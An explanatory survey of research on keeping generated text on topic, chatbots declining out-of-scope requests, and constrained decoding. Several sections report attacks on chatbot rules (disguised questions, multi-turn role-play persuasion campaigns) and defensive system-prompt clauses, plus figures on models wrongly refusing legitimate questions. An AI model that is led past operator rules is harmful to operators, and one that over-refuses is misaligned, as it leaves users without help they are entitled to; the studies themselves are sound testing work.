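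The gap in topic accuracy between Prior CTG and Llama 2 narrowed when Lorandi and Belz requested a sentiment and a topic together. By majority vote of the classifiers, Prior CTG's topic score fell from 82.7% to 64.9%, while that of Llama 2, prompted without examples, barely changed, from 56.0% to 55.7%. Prior CTG got both properties right in 53.9% of texts and Llama 2 in 48.4%. Adding a requirement to a prompt takes no extra setup.

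Llama 2 also wrote more fluently than Prior CTG and GeDi, according to a measure based on the probability other language models assign to the text. That measure can miss repetition. CTRL, which selects a genre by control code, came first on fluency, but only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 89.1% for GeDi. No people read the outputs for the study, so it cannot establish which system's texts readers would consider on topic.

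### A test in which prompting won

Ashok and Póczos found the opposite. They had Mistral 7B Instruct, a model about a tenth the size of Llama 2 70B, continue 20 general phrases, such as "This essay discusses", on a single topic, world news. In the prompt without examples, they told the model to continue the text and make it about world events. They also applied four older methods to the same model, and the paper's first author wrote continuations as a human baseline. Three paid raters scored each text from 1 to 10 on how well it fitted the topic.

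| Method | Topic score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no examples | 7.89 | 7.72 |
| Human writer | 7.84 | 7.68 |
| Prompt, two examples | 7.72 | 7.67 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.21 | 7.34 |
| DExperts | 7.20 | 6.40 |
| FUDGE | 7.14 | 7.27 |
| Air | 6.97 | 7.11 |
| No control | 6.79 | 6.38 |

The raters used a narrow part of the scale. Text written with no mention of world news still scored 6.79, about one point below the human writer. The prompt's lead of 0.68 over the best older method is large for that range, but its lead of 0.05 over the human is negligible with 20 openings and one writer.

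The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because they tested different older methods of controlling topic. Ashok and Póczos did not test Prior CTG or GeDi, the winners in Lorandi and Belz's comparison. The older methods they did test may have been at a disadvantage, since these relied on a classifier trained on text that Mistral had generated and GPT-3.5 had labelled. For most tasks Ashok and Póczos could generate up to 30,000 training texts, but for topic they had only 20 openings and generated 50 continuations of each, or 1,000 texts in all.

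The prompted models also performed very differently in the two studies. The smaller model did better, so size cannot explain the difference. The choice of topic cannot explain it either, because World was among the hardest labels for Lorandi and Belz's prompted models but the one on which Mistral matched a person. More likely causes are the wording ("about World events" is a clearer request than "a World topic"), the open-ended phrases that the model had to continue, and the use of human raters, who can give partial credit to an essay on teaching in the Arab World that a classifier has to accept or reject. Running the AG News classifiers on Ashok and Póczos's texts would show how much of the difference comes from measurement.

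The studies suggest that a specialised system is better at keeping to the fixed set of categories it was built for. A clearly worded prompt does about as well as a person when the request is a broad subject and the text is short. Neither study tested a leaflet. Lorandi and Belz capped the prompted models' outputs at 100 tokens and Prior CTG's at 50, so the texts had little room to drift off topic.

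### Prompts found by machine

A search can also find the wording of a prompt, as in Bhargava and colleagues' work on single next tokens. In *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021) searched for prompts that would keep whole passages on a topic. Their method needs only the model's output and a way to score it, not the model's weights.

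Researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores instead of correct answers, to train a small network to write prompts. The program placed each prompt before one of 20 openings, and a version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters wrote two continuations. A classifier scored how well these fitted the wanted topic, a second score rewarded fluent text, and the network adjusted its next prompts to raise the total. For the final test, the researchers generated 100 continuations from each prompt.

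The prompts were tested on seven topics, from law to the military. The average topic score was 60.8 out of 100 for prompts of up to 5 tokens, 70.6 for up to 10 and 74.6 for up to 15. On the same model, GeDi averaged 46.0 and PPLM 20.7. GeDi may have done badly on some topics because the tokenizer splits their names in two, which GeDi's training did not cover. The prompts were also much faster, at 0.07 seconds per sentence compared with 1.05 for GeDi and 5.58 for PPLM, because the model generates normally once the prompt is in place.

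Few of these prompts are sentences a person would write. The science prompt was "the chemical microscope is", and the military prompt was "arms defense battalion battalion cavalry". They work because GPT-2 has had no instruction tuning, so words associated with a subject make related words more likely, even if the prompt is ungrammatical.

The scores probably overstate the control achieved, because the network was trained to score well on the same classifier that measured its success. Text can also match a broad topic label while covering only a narrow subtopic. The prompt for politics was "the primary referendum is", and both sample continuations printed for it concern a referendum on membership of the European Union. They count as politics, but they wouldn't help someone who wanted an essay on city council elections.

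Guo and colleagues did not test a plain request such as "write about science", so the experiment does not show that natural wording is inferior. On a model without instruction tuning, such a request might well have done worse than a string of scientific terms. An instruction-tuned model should handle the plain request better, but topical vocabulary probably still has some influence. This could work against a clinic that adds "do not discuss premiums, deductibles or plan types" to its prompt, because the instruction itself puts insurance terms into the context.

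### When style changes the subject

Ordinary prompts usually specify more than a topic. In *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation with Prompt Constraints*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) break "Create a short and funny joke about research" into four constraints: a document type (joke), a structure (short), a style (funny) and a subject (research). They wrote 288 prompts that varied the style and structure across several subjects, and generated ten outputs from each with a 2022 version of GPT-3. Paid raters scored the outputs' style from −2 to 2.

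How well GPT-3 followed a requested style depended on the subject. For a functional style, it scored 1.67 and 1.53 (with two wordings of the request) when the subject was writing a paper, but only 0.27 and 0.40 when it was sunsets. On sunsets, it scored 1.77 for a poetic style but only 0.07 for a prosaic one. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned which styles usually accompany which subjects, instead of learning style separately. Rewording the request could matter as much as changing the subject. A request for flowery prose about writing a paper scored 1.03 in one form and −0.13 in another with the same meaning. The raters agreed only modestly, so small differences between scores mean little.

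When a style was too hard for GPT-3, the model tended to treat it as the topic. It wrote about funny things without being funny when asked for a humorous passage, and about anger when asked for a passage that would make the reader angry. Similarly, a clinic that wanted a reassuring leaflet about the vaccine might have received one about the importance of feeling reassured. A classifier with the label Health would miss this failure, as would a check for the word "vaccine". Adding a definition or a worked example of the style to the prompt raised the scores, mainly by improving the humorous passages, but the results were still far from ideal.

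### Evidence on current models

Few published studies measure topic control on its own in single texts by models from 2025 and 2026. Research on these models has mostly tested other requirements, such as the word counts and forbidden words in Eliav's tests. Kruthof's research briefs come closer, because a proposal that abandons its brief has in a sense changed its subject, but the models abandoned those briefs under pressure from a user over several turns.

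The Llama 2 and Falcon scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often a current model writes about the wrong broad subject. A 7-billion-parameter model already matched a human writer on a broad topic in 2024, and current models probably rarely miss the subject of a request as simple as "write about the flu vaccine". Gradual drift, as in the insurance passage, is a more plausible failure, and a single label for the whole text can miss it. A better test would have raters or a judge model compare each paragraph with the request, then report the share of paragraphs that stay on topic and where the text first goes off topic. The tester would still have to decide beforehand whether the paragraph on coverage counts as on topic.

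## Staying within an assigned subject in conversation

A model asked to write a leaflet about the flu vaccine only has to follow the prompt. An airline's booking chatbot must also recognise and decline requests outside its scope (the subjects its operator allows), even though it could answer most of them well. Each user message is also a prompt that makes a direct answer likely, so the system prompt has to outweigh it. A model's skill at writing on a requested topic is therefore no evidence that it will decline requests outside its scope.

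OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, but not every model follows such a ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicting system and user instructions about format and style. Some models followed the system prompt more often, some followed the user more often, and for others the source of the instruction made little difference. The conflicts did not involve subject matter, which other researchers have tested.

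### Obvious and subtle distractors

A distractor is a user message that draws a chatbot away from its assigned subject. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*, give the example of a bot that books flights and has just confirmed one to Miami. If the user then asks for a good book to read, the change of subject is obvious. A question about the best beaches near Miami is also outside the task of reserving flights, but it is harder to catch because it follows naturally from the booking.

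Staying on topic is difficult partly because the system prompt may not make clear what counts as off topic. With the prompt "help the user book a flight", for example, it is unclear whether an airline's bot should answer a question about beaches. Some airlines would be glad for it to recommend one. The question is a distractor only if the operator wants the bot to discuss only flights.

Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA built a dataset to train and test models on this task. Language models generated nearly all of it. They produced 60 scenarios in each of nine domains, including health, banking and taxes. For each scenario, they then generated a detailed system prompt and two conversations that kept to it. The resulting 1,080 conversations average about 20 turns each. For every conversation, a model also generated five distractors and selected where to insert them.

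These distractors were too easy, so the researchers had two specialists in dialogue systems write five harder ones for each of 20 banking dialogues. In a conversation about foreign exchange, the machine-written distractor was a question about the bank's community outreach programmes, while the human-written one was about whether a visa application for Japan also required proof of where the money came from. The human-written distractors were closer in meaning to the bot's previous message, according to a numerical measure of similarity.

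Some of the dataset's distractors are debatable. In a conversation about closing a bank account, one specialist had the user ask how many pending transactions they had. The dataset counts this as a distractor, but a bank might well want its bot to answer, since pending transactions can affect when an account closes.

### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of distractors that the bot refused, and precision is the share of its refusals that were aimed at distractors. A bot that refuses everything has perfect recall, but its precision is poor because it also refuses legitimate questions. Refusing only one blatant distractor gives perfect precision and almost no recall.

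| Model | Recall, machine-written distractors | Recall, human-written distractors | Precision, human-written test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.0% | 52.5% | 94.5% |
| Mixtral Instruct | 47.3% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | not given | 16.1% | 100% |
| 8B model, fine-tuned | not given | 81.0% | 96.4% |
| 43B model, fine-tuned on GPT-4 Turbo's data | 99.2% | 74.7% | 96.1% |
| 43B model, fine-tuned on Mixtral's data | 99.8% | 94.9% | 80.3% |

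GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest models available, answered nearly half of the human-written distractors. Fine-tuning on the dataset helped a great deal. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way caught 81% of the distractors, although its training included no banking dialogues.

The model in the last row caught the most distractors, but about one in five of its refusals was a mistake. For every 100 distractors, it correctly refused about 95 of them and wrongly refused about 23 legitimate messages. It still answered 96.7% of legitimate messages, which greatly outnumbered distractors. Precision depends on how common distractors are, so a bot that rarely receives one could have low precision while turning away few legitimate users.

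The human-written test has only about 100 distractors, all in dialogues about banking. At that size, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way, and probably more, because each dialogue supplied five distractors. The scoring was also crude. The system prompt gave every model a set refusal to use, and a program looked for phrases such as "I am sorry" or "related to the scenario". A bot that steered the user back to the task in its own words could be counted as having followed the distractor. The fine-tuned models, by contrast, had practised the set refusal in training.

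The test also measures more than topic adherence. Sreedhar and colleagues used a language model to identify which rule each distractor broke. About half of the human-written distractors broke a rule about allowed or forbidden subjects, compared with 71% of the machine-written ones. The rest broke rules about how the conversation should proceed or its tone.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo directly whether the user's last message respected the scenario, and told it to think step by step, its recall on the human-written distractors rose only from 52.5% to 57.6%. Most of its misses therefore probably occurred because it failed to identify the message as out of scope or judged the scope differently from the specialists, not because it recognised a distractor and answered anyway.

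### Newer models and disguised requests

Models from 2025 refuse obvious distractors far more reliably than earlier ones. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) created 21 bots with narrow jobs, such as answering human-resources questions or scheduling medical appointments. Each bot's system prompt listed what it should and should not do, told it to resist attempts to override its rules, and included a set refusal and worked examples.

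Each bot received 50 questions in English that three annotators had unanimously judged to be in scope. It also received 3,351 questions on unrelated subjects from a standard multiple-choice test. Finally, a Llama model rewrote the test questions to look like part of the bot's business without changing the information requested. The table shows some of the English results.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
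|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The strongest models refused nearly every plain question, but GPT-5 answered more than a third of the disguised ones. Llama 3.3 answered almost all of the disguised questions. Unlike most models, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused disguised questions far more often than plain ones. It may have treated the disguised ones as attempts at manipulation and the plain ones as harmless requests for help, though the experiment did not test this.

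Lei and colleagues also report that letting a model reason before it answers makes it worse at refusing. On average, the Qwen models refused 50% of plain off-topic questions with reasoning switched on and 74% with it switched off. But the effect differed between models, so an operator would have to test the particular model. Reasoning cut refusals by the 32-billion-parameter model from 97% to 38% and raised those by the 30-billion-parameter model from 82% to nearly 100%.

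The question about Miami's beaches differs from both sets of off-topic questions. An exam question disguised as a human-resources query tests whether a bot can recognize the disguise. The beach question is undisguised, but the operator may not have made clear whether it is off topic. A model could therefore do very well on *OffTopicEval* and still answer questions about beaches.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including the newer GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the system prompt tests, each system prompt contained a rule, and a single user message was meant to get the model to break it. Some messages did this openly and others indirectly, for instance by requesting something the model could hardly supply without breaking the rule.

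Models followed rules about topic and stance more often than any other kind, 93.8% of the time on average. They followed rules confining them to a permitted topic 97.1% of the time on average, but obeyed a ban on calling any software tool only 53.2% of the time. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both followed about 98% of the topic and stance rules, while Qwen 3 235B followed 72.6%. A single message therefore rarely gets a good current model to break a clearly stated limit on subject, but a 2% failure rate still means 20 lapses in every 1,000 attempts.

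Firmer wording helps models keep to a rule. McCauley and colleagues tested this with messages that openly asked the model to break the rule. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance across all kinds of rule from 78.3% to 93.2%. Telling the model exactly how to refuse lowered the average to 85.0%, but a pass then required the prescribed refusal as well as obedience to the rule, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

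### Drift over several turns

Sreedhar and colleagues inserted distractors at different points in 20 dialogues and measured how often each model answered them. Mixtral's rate rose from 26% at the first turn to 52% at the ninth. GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 14% to 19%, too small a change to mean much with so few dialogues. For NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 22% to 86% between the same turns when it had not been trained on the dataset. After training, the model answered no more than 2% of the distractors at any point.

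A persistent user both lengthens a conversation and puts pressure on the chatbot, so the effects of length and pressure are easy to confuse. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*. They wrote 300 company policies for chatbots in 30 industries and picked out 1,100 prohibitions that a judge could check from the conversation alone. For example, a policy might forbid a school's assistant to edit student essays. Many of the prohibitions concern scope, but others cover matters such as how much technical detail to disclose.

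The researchers made the forbidden request in a single message, after two to four permitted requests, or at the end of a planned campaign. In the campaigns, one model devised strategies and another carried them out in up to seven turns. The table shows the percentage of prohibitions that each model clearly broke.

| Model | Single message | After ordinary requests | Planned campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
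| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |

A few ordinary turns made almost no difference, except to the smallest of these models. Persuasion had a large effect, particularly when the user framed the request as role-play or as a document the company might need. The campaign figures are high partly because the attacker could try up to five strategies for each prohibition and needed only one to succeed. If the attempts were independent, a 5.6% chance of success for each would produce GPT-4o's 25.1%. The judge was also a language model, and it agreed only moderately with two human annotators.

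Including the policy in the system prompt still reduced GPT-4o's clearly forbidden answers in these experiments, from 9.6% of single requests to 0.2%. Prompts of this kind work well when people wander off the subject, but much less well against those determined to change it.

Answering one off-topic question can make a model more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues had several models, acting as a human-resources bot, answer one disguised off-topic question, and then asked them another off-topic question. Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53.0% after it had answered the disguised one. Its refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 68.9% to 2.8%. Mistral 24B continued to refuse plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. The off-topic reply probably becomes an example for the model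 to follow.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) found that distractors were generally more effective when spread over several exchanges, each with an answer, than when put together in one user message. The model had more difficulty staying on task as the number of these exchanges increased.

None of these experiments goes much beyond ten user turns. Canaverde and colleagues ran the 50-turn conversations described earlier, but they left out rules about content and tested only rules about matters such as style, format and length. Their results suggest that a growing list of instructions makes drift worse. When the user introduced up to three rules one after another, average accuracy fell by 63% between the first turn and the last, more than twice the fall for a single rule. It is unknown whether adherence to an assigned subject declines at a similar rate over 50 turns. It could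 last longer, because on-topic exchanges reinforce a subject more than they reinforce a rule such as avoiding pronouns.

### Refusing legitimate questions

A bot can also fail by turning away people it is supposed to help. In Lei and colleagues' tests GPT-4o mini refused 35% of legitimate questions and Mistral 24B refused 27%, so their good records on off-topic questions owe something to a habit of refusing. The researchers combine the two kinds of error in one score:

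score = 2AR / (A + R)

Here A is the percentage of legitimate questions accepted and R is the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. This formula, the harmonic mean, penalises a model that does well on one and badly on the other, so a model that refused everything would score zero. For GPT-5, A is 99.05 and R is 80.87, which gives a score of 89.0.

The formula treats the two errors as equally serious and ignores how often each kind of message arrives, which can matter more than the rates themselves. Lei and colleagues tried to improve refusals by adding a reminder to the user's message. One reminder told the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt, and another asked it to reduce the user's question to its simplest form before responding. With one of these reminders, the share of disguised questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused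 rose from 37.3% to 93.8%, but the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 96.7% to 56.6%.

Suppose the airline's bot receives 1,000 messages a day, 950 about flights and 50 disguised requests for something else. At those rates, the reminder would stop about 28 more disguised requests each day but also turn away about 381 more flight questions. Few airlines would accept that, yet the combined score fell by only 8.5 points, from 79.9 to 71.4.

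The same kind of reminder can do almost no harm on another model. When Lei and colleagues told Llama 3.3 to focus on the system prompt, its refusals of disguised questions in English rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, while its acceptance of legitimate questions fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%. For Mistral 24B in Chinese, the instruction cut acceptance of legitimate questions from 75% to 30%. Wording that works for one model and language may therefore make a bot built on another reject many legitimate questions, and a test that contains only distractors would not detect this.

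Methods that act inside the network face the same trade-off. In *EnSToM*, Suh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) worked with Llama 2 7B and the *CantTalkAboutThis* data. They computed the average difference between the model's activations when it refused a distractor and when it answered one, then added this difference to the activations during generation. This raised the share of distractors refused from 28% with a prompt alone to 80%, but lowered the share of on-topic messages answered from 94% to 70%.

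Applying the same push to every message made the model refuse more on-topic messages as well as more distractors. Suh and colleagues therefore varied the push's strength according to the uncertainty of the middle layers' next-token predictions, which tended to differ between the two kinds of message. The best-balanced version improved on the uniform push, refusing 71% of distractors and answering 90% of on-topic messages.

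A similar pattern appears in safety refusals. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.84 between how often models refused harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones that merely looked sensitive. But a model can refuse out-of-scope questions without refusing many legitimate ones. On *OffTopicEval*, Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of out-of-scope questions and accepted almost every legitimate one. McCauley and colleagues' results are also encouraging. When the user's request was compatible with the rule in the system prompt, models passed 96.6% of the time on average, so they could rarely have over-refused in clear cases.

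How a bot handles borderline cases depends more on the operator's choices. The help desk in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) assists scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. Before the bot answers, a separate call to a language model classifies each message. The classifier allows a wide range of subjects, including general methods in structural biology and simple greetings, and rejects sales pitches, job applications and spam. The range is wide enough that a scientist who strays slightly from the submission process still gets an answer, and the excluded messages are easy to recognise.

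The form of a refusal also affects how much harm a mistake does. Sreedhar and colleagues tried replacing the fixed refusal with replies that briefly acknowledge the question and return to the task. In their example, a customer arranging an international transfer asks how banks choose security questions. The bot answers that the questions protect the customer, then goes back to resetting the password needed for the transfer. If the bot has misjudged a legitimate question, a reply like this makes it easy for the customer to ask again.

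## How a decoder enforces the form of an output

The classifier in front of the protein help desk has to return one of two labels, because the software that reads its output can't use a reply like "I'd say this is probably in scope". Developers who need a fixed form can have the decoder enforce it, a technique called constrained decoding. For example, a clinic's software might ask a model whether a patient should have the flu vaccine today and restrict the answer field to "yes", "no" or "refer", where "refer" sends the case to a nurse.

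### Masking one token at a time

The decoder tracks how much of the rule the output has already satisfied, which is called the rule's state. At the start of the field, all three values are still possible. Suppose the tokenizer splits "refer" into "re" and "fer". The decoder then allows "yes", "no" and "re", because each leaves at least one valid completion. It disallows "not" and "It" (as in "It depends"), because none of the three values begins with either token.

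Next, the decoder sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero, a step known as masking. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, Z, so that they again add up to 1:

q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is allowed, and 0 otherwise.

| Next token | Probability from the model | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| It | 40% | 0% |
| yes | 30% | 60% |
| no | 15% | 30% |
| re | 5% | 10% |
| all others | 10% | 0% |

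Here Z is 50%, so the probability of each allowed token doubles. The decoder samples from the last column and updates the state. If it draws "re", only "fer" can follow, so "fer" gets a probability of 100%, however low a probability the model assigned it. After a complete value, the decoder allows only the end of the field.

### Grammars and schemas

Most software needs output with more than one field. JSON is a common text format that stores data as named fields inside braces, and a JSON Schema specifies which fields a record must have and what kind of value each may hold. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the company enforces a developer's schema. Its system converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that generates every valid record and nothing else. After each token, the system uses the grammar to determine which tokens may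 come next. For instance, an opening brace is valid at the start of a record but not in the middle of a field name. Preparing the grammar delays the first request with a new schema, usually by less than ten seconds.

Some other systems use a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states. This is enough to limit an output to "yes", "no" or "refer", but it can't match brackets when there is no limit on how deeply they nest, because it would need a new state for each level. OpenAI chose grammars partly because they can describe records that contain other records of the same kind.

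### Soundness and completeness

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly what a constrained decoder can guarantee. A prefix (the text so far) is completable if some continuation satisfies the rule. In the clinic's field, "re" is completable and "rea" is not. A program called a monitor accepts or rejects each prefix. The monitor is sound if every prefix it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts every completable prefix.

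An unsound monitor might accept "rea", which leaves the decoder with no valid way to continue, so it has to backtrack or stop. An incomplete monitor might reject "re", and the software would then never refer a patient to a nurse, though it would appear to work because every output would be valid.

The same terms apply to the decoder as a whole, which is sound if every text it returns satisfies the rule and complete if it can return every text that does. The algorithm that Nagy and colleagues describe checks the finished text before returning it, so its outputs are valid even if the monitor is unsound. They also prove that, with a complete monitor, top-k and top-p sampling are at least as likely to return each valid text as they would be without the constraint. Beam search, which develops several partial texts at once and keeps the best, has no such guarantee, because removing one candidate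 makes room for another.

A monitor can be both sound and complete for context-free grammars, but not for some rules about meaning, such as correct types in a program.

### When the guarantee lapses

A sound monitor ensures that the text can still be completed, but not that the model will complete it. If the output reaches its token limit, the record stops partway through. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal replaces the record. OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer guides, each titled *Structured outputs*, list both exceptions. Software can detect either one because the response indicates whether the model refused or ran out of tokens.

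Anthropic also describes an exception for fields that may hold only listed values. The output can differ from the list in capitalisation, with no signal that this has happened. A clinic that allowed "refer to nurse" might receive "refer to Nurse", and a program looking for an exact match would not recognise it.

Developers can also write rules that the decoder does not support. Anthropic's system can require a dose to be a number, but it can't keep that number below a safe limit because it doesn't enforce minimums or maximums. It returns an error when a schema contains such a rule. Anthropic's Python library can rewrite the schema and check the limit after the response is finished. The system also rejects schemas that are too complex, such as those with more than 24 optional fields.

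Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the output's form. A decoder restricted to "yes", "no" and "refer" can still output "yes" for a patient who should have been referred to a nurse.

### Compliance with and without a constraint

OpenAI tested its models on complex schemas when it introduced the feature in August 2024. A GPT-4 model from 2023 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A new GPT-4o model, trained to understand schemas, matched it 93% of the time without a constraint and 100% with one. Much of the improvement therefore came without the constraint. At 93%, however, a service handling 1,000 requests a day would still receive about 70 records a day that didn't match the schema.

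Prompts alone did much worse in a later test of six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested these models on reasoning questions that they had to answer in four formats, with and without masking.

| Format | Valid with a prompt alone | Valid with masking |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 65.0% | 96.2% |
| XML | 60.7% | 97.0% |
| Markdown | 46.5% | 94.3% |
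| LaTeX | 50.5% | 81.4% |
| All formats | 55.7% | 92.2% |

A correct mask stops the decoder from completing an invalid output, so the remaining failures are probably software bugs or outputs cut off by the token limit.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between prompting alone and constrained decoding in newer and larger open models too. The models were given eight names and asked for the last letter of each, with the reasoning and the answer in one JSON record. Qwen3.5-27B produced a readable record 82.4% of the time from the prompt alone and 93.8% of the time under the constraint. When it could reason in ordinary text first and put only the answer in JSON, the rates were 88.7% and 99.9%. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 100% on the single-record version, partly because the strict scoring rejected valid records wrapped in code-block markers, which many programs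 would simply remove.

These open models are weaker than the best closed ones, which probably need the constraint less often for simple schemas. Anthropic advises developers who reach its complexity limits to enforce the format only for tools where a violation would cause real problems, and to rely on the model to follow the format without enforcement for simpler tools.

### How masking distorts probabilities

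Masking depends on whether a valid completion exists, not on how likely the model is to write it, so it can greatly change how often each valid answer appears.

Suppose that for another patient the model starts the field with the token "re" with probability 0.9 or "no" with probability 0.1. After "re", it nearly always continues with "commended", and it completes "refer" with probability only 0.01. After "no", it ends the field with probability 0.9.

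Both tokens can lead to a valid value, so the mask leaves their probabilities unchanged. If the decoder draws "re", the mask then forces it to complete "refer". Masking therefore produces "refer" 90% of the time.

The alternative is to condition on the whole output being valid, which is equivalent to letting the model write freely many times and keeping only the valid answers. The model would write "refer" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "no" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so "refer" would make up 0.009/0.099, or about 9%, of the valid answers.

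| Output | No constraint | Masking | True conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| refer | 0.9% | 90% | 9.1% |
| no | 9% | 10% | 90.9% |
| anything invalid | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

Greedy decoding has the same problem. It would pick "re" and return "refer" every time, although "no" is ten times as likely to be the model's complete answer.

True conditioning may not give the clinic a better answer either. The model's most likely reply was "recommended", which means yes, and both methods exclude it. The distortion is large here because most of the model's probability is on text that the rule forbids. A prompt that lists the three permitted values should shift that probability to "yes" before masking. Anthropic does something similar for all its structured outputs by automatically adding a system prompt that explains the expected format.

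### Sampling methods that correct the distortion

A decoder could remove the distortion by choosing each token with probability proportional to p(v) · c(v), where c(v) is the probability that the model, generating without constraints after token v, would produce a valid text. In the example, c is 0.01 for "re" and 0.9 for "no". Masking in effect replaces both with 1. Calculating c exactly would usually require adding up the probabilities of far too many continuations, so practical methods either estimate c or avoid using it.

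Rejection sampling generates complete texts without a constraint and discards the invalid ones. This gives exactly the right probabilities. It would take about ten attempts per valid answer in the clinic's example, but it becomes impractical when valid texts are rare. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B wrote 500 test files for the database program SQLite, only 2 satisfied the grammar.

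An earlier method, ASAp, updates its estimate of c as it samples. Whenever a sample reaches an invalid prefix, ASAp subtracts that prefix's probability from the estimate. The estimates eventually become correct, but this can take thousands of samples, and they can be badly wrong until then. In the SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the correct distribution than samples from ordinary masking.

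Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a text produced by masking and revise it repeatedly. At each step, their sampler keeps the beginning of the text up to a randomly chosen point and generates a new ending, again with masking. It then decides whether to replace the old text with the new one. In the simplest version, which regenerates the whole text each time, it replaces text w with text w′ with probability

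min(1, P(w′)·q(w) / (P(w)·q(w′)))

where P is a text's probability without the constraint and q is its probability under masking. The rule favours texts that masking produces too rarely. In the clinic's example, a sampler holding "refer" always switches when it draws "no". A sampler holding "no" switches to "refer" only one time in 90 when it draws it. The share of "refer" falls from 90% at the start to 34% after ten steps and 17% after twenty, on its way to 9%.

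Every text along the way is valid, and the researchers prove that the probabilities move steadily towards the correct ones, as long as the sampler always has some chance of restarting from the beginning. The sampler must generate many texts, in whole or in part, to obtain one. That can be worthwhile in fuzzing, where engineers look for bugs by feeding a program many varied inputs. Fuzzers that started from these samples reached more of the tested programs' code than fuzzers that started from masked or ASAp samples. A clinic that needs one answer per patient would gain more from a clear prompt and a well-chosen list of values.

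### Whether enforcing a format makes answers worse

Many developers worry that a strict format makes a model reason worse. The best-known evidence for this comes from Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024). *Let Me Speak Freely?* tested five models on tasks that included school mathematics problems and joining the last letters of several words. The models generally reasoned best in ordinary text and worst in JSON mode, a setting that ensures valid JSON but not a particular schema.

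Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. An enforced schema can put the reasoning first, but developers have to set it up correctly. Anthropic's system writes required fields before optional ones, so a required answer will precede an optional explanation even if the schema lists the explanation first.

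Tam and colleagues also tested the schema enforcement that OpenAI had just released, using GPT-4o mini.

| Task | Ordinary text | Format requested in the prompt | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The enforced schema did at least as well as the prompt-only format on every task, although several of the differences are small compared with the variation between prompts. Masking therefore seems unlikely to have caused most of the loss. Even without masking, GPT-3.5 Turbo's mathematics score fell from 74.7% to 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON with a specific schema instead of JSON of any kind, although nearly all its JSON was readable.

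On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat ordinary text. It markedly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that narrowing the possible answers prevented mistakes.

Lee and colleagues separated the prompt's effect from the decoder's by running the same prompts with and without masking. The open models they tested averaged 61.5% accuracy in ordinary text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those 39 the prompt alone was enough to produce the change.

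Asking for a format tended to shorten the answer. Where the answer became shorter, the median reduction was 162 tokens. Correct answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. This suggests that the models were leaving out some of their working. Having the model answer in ordinary text first and then reformat the answer in a second step improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and reduced it in 2.

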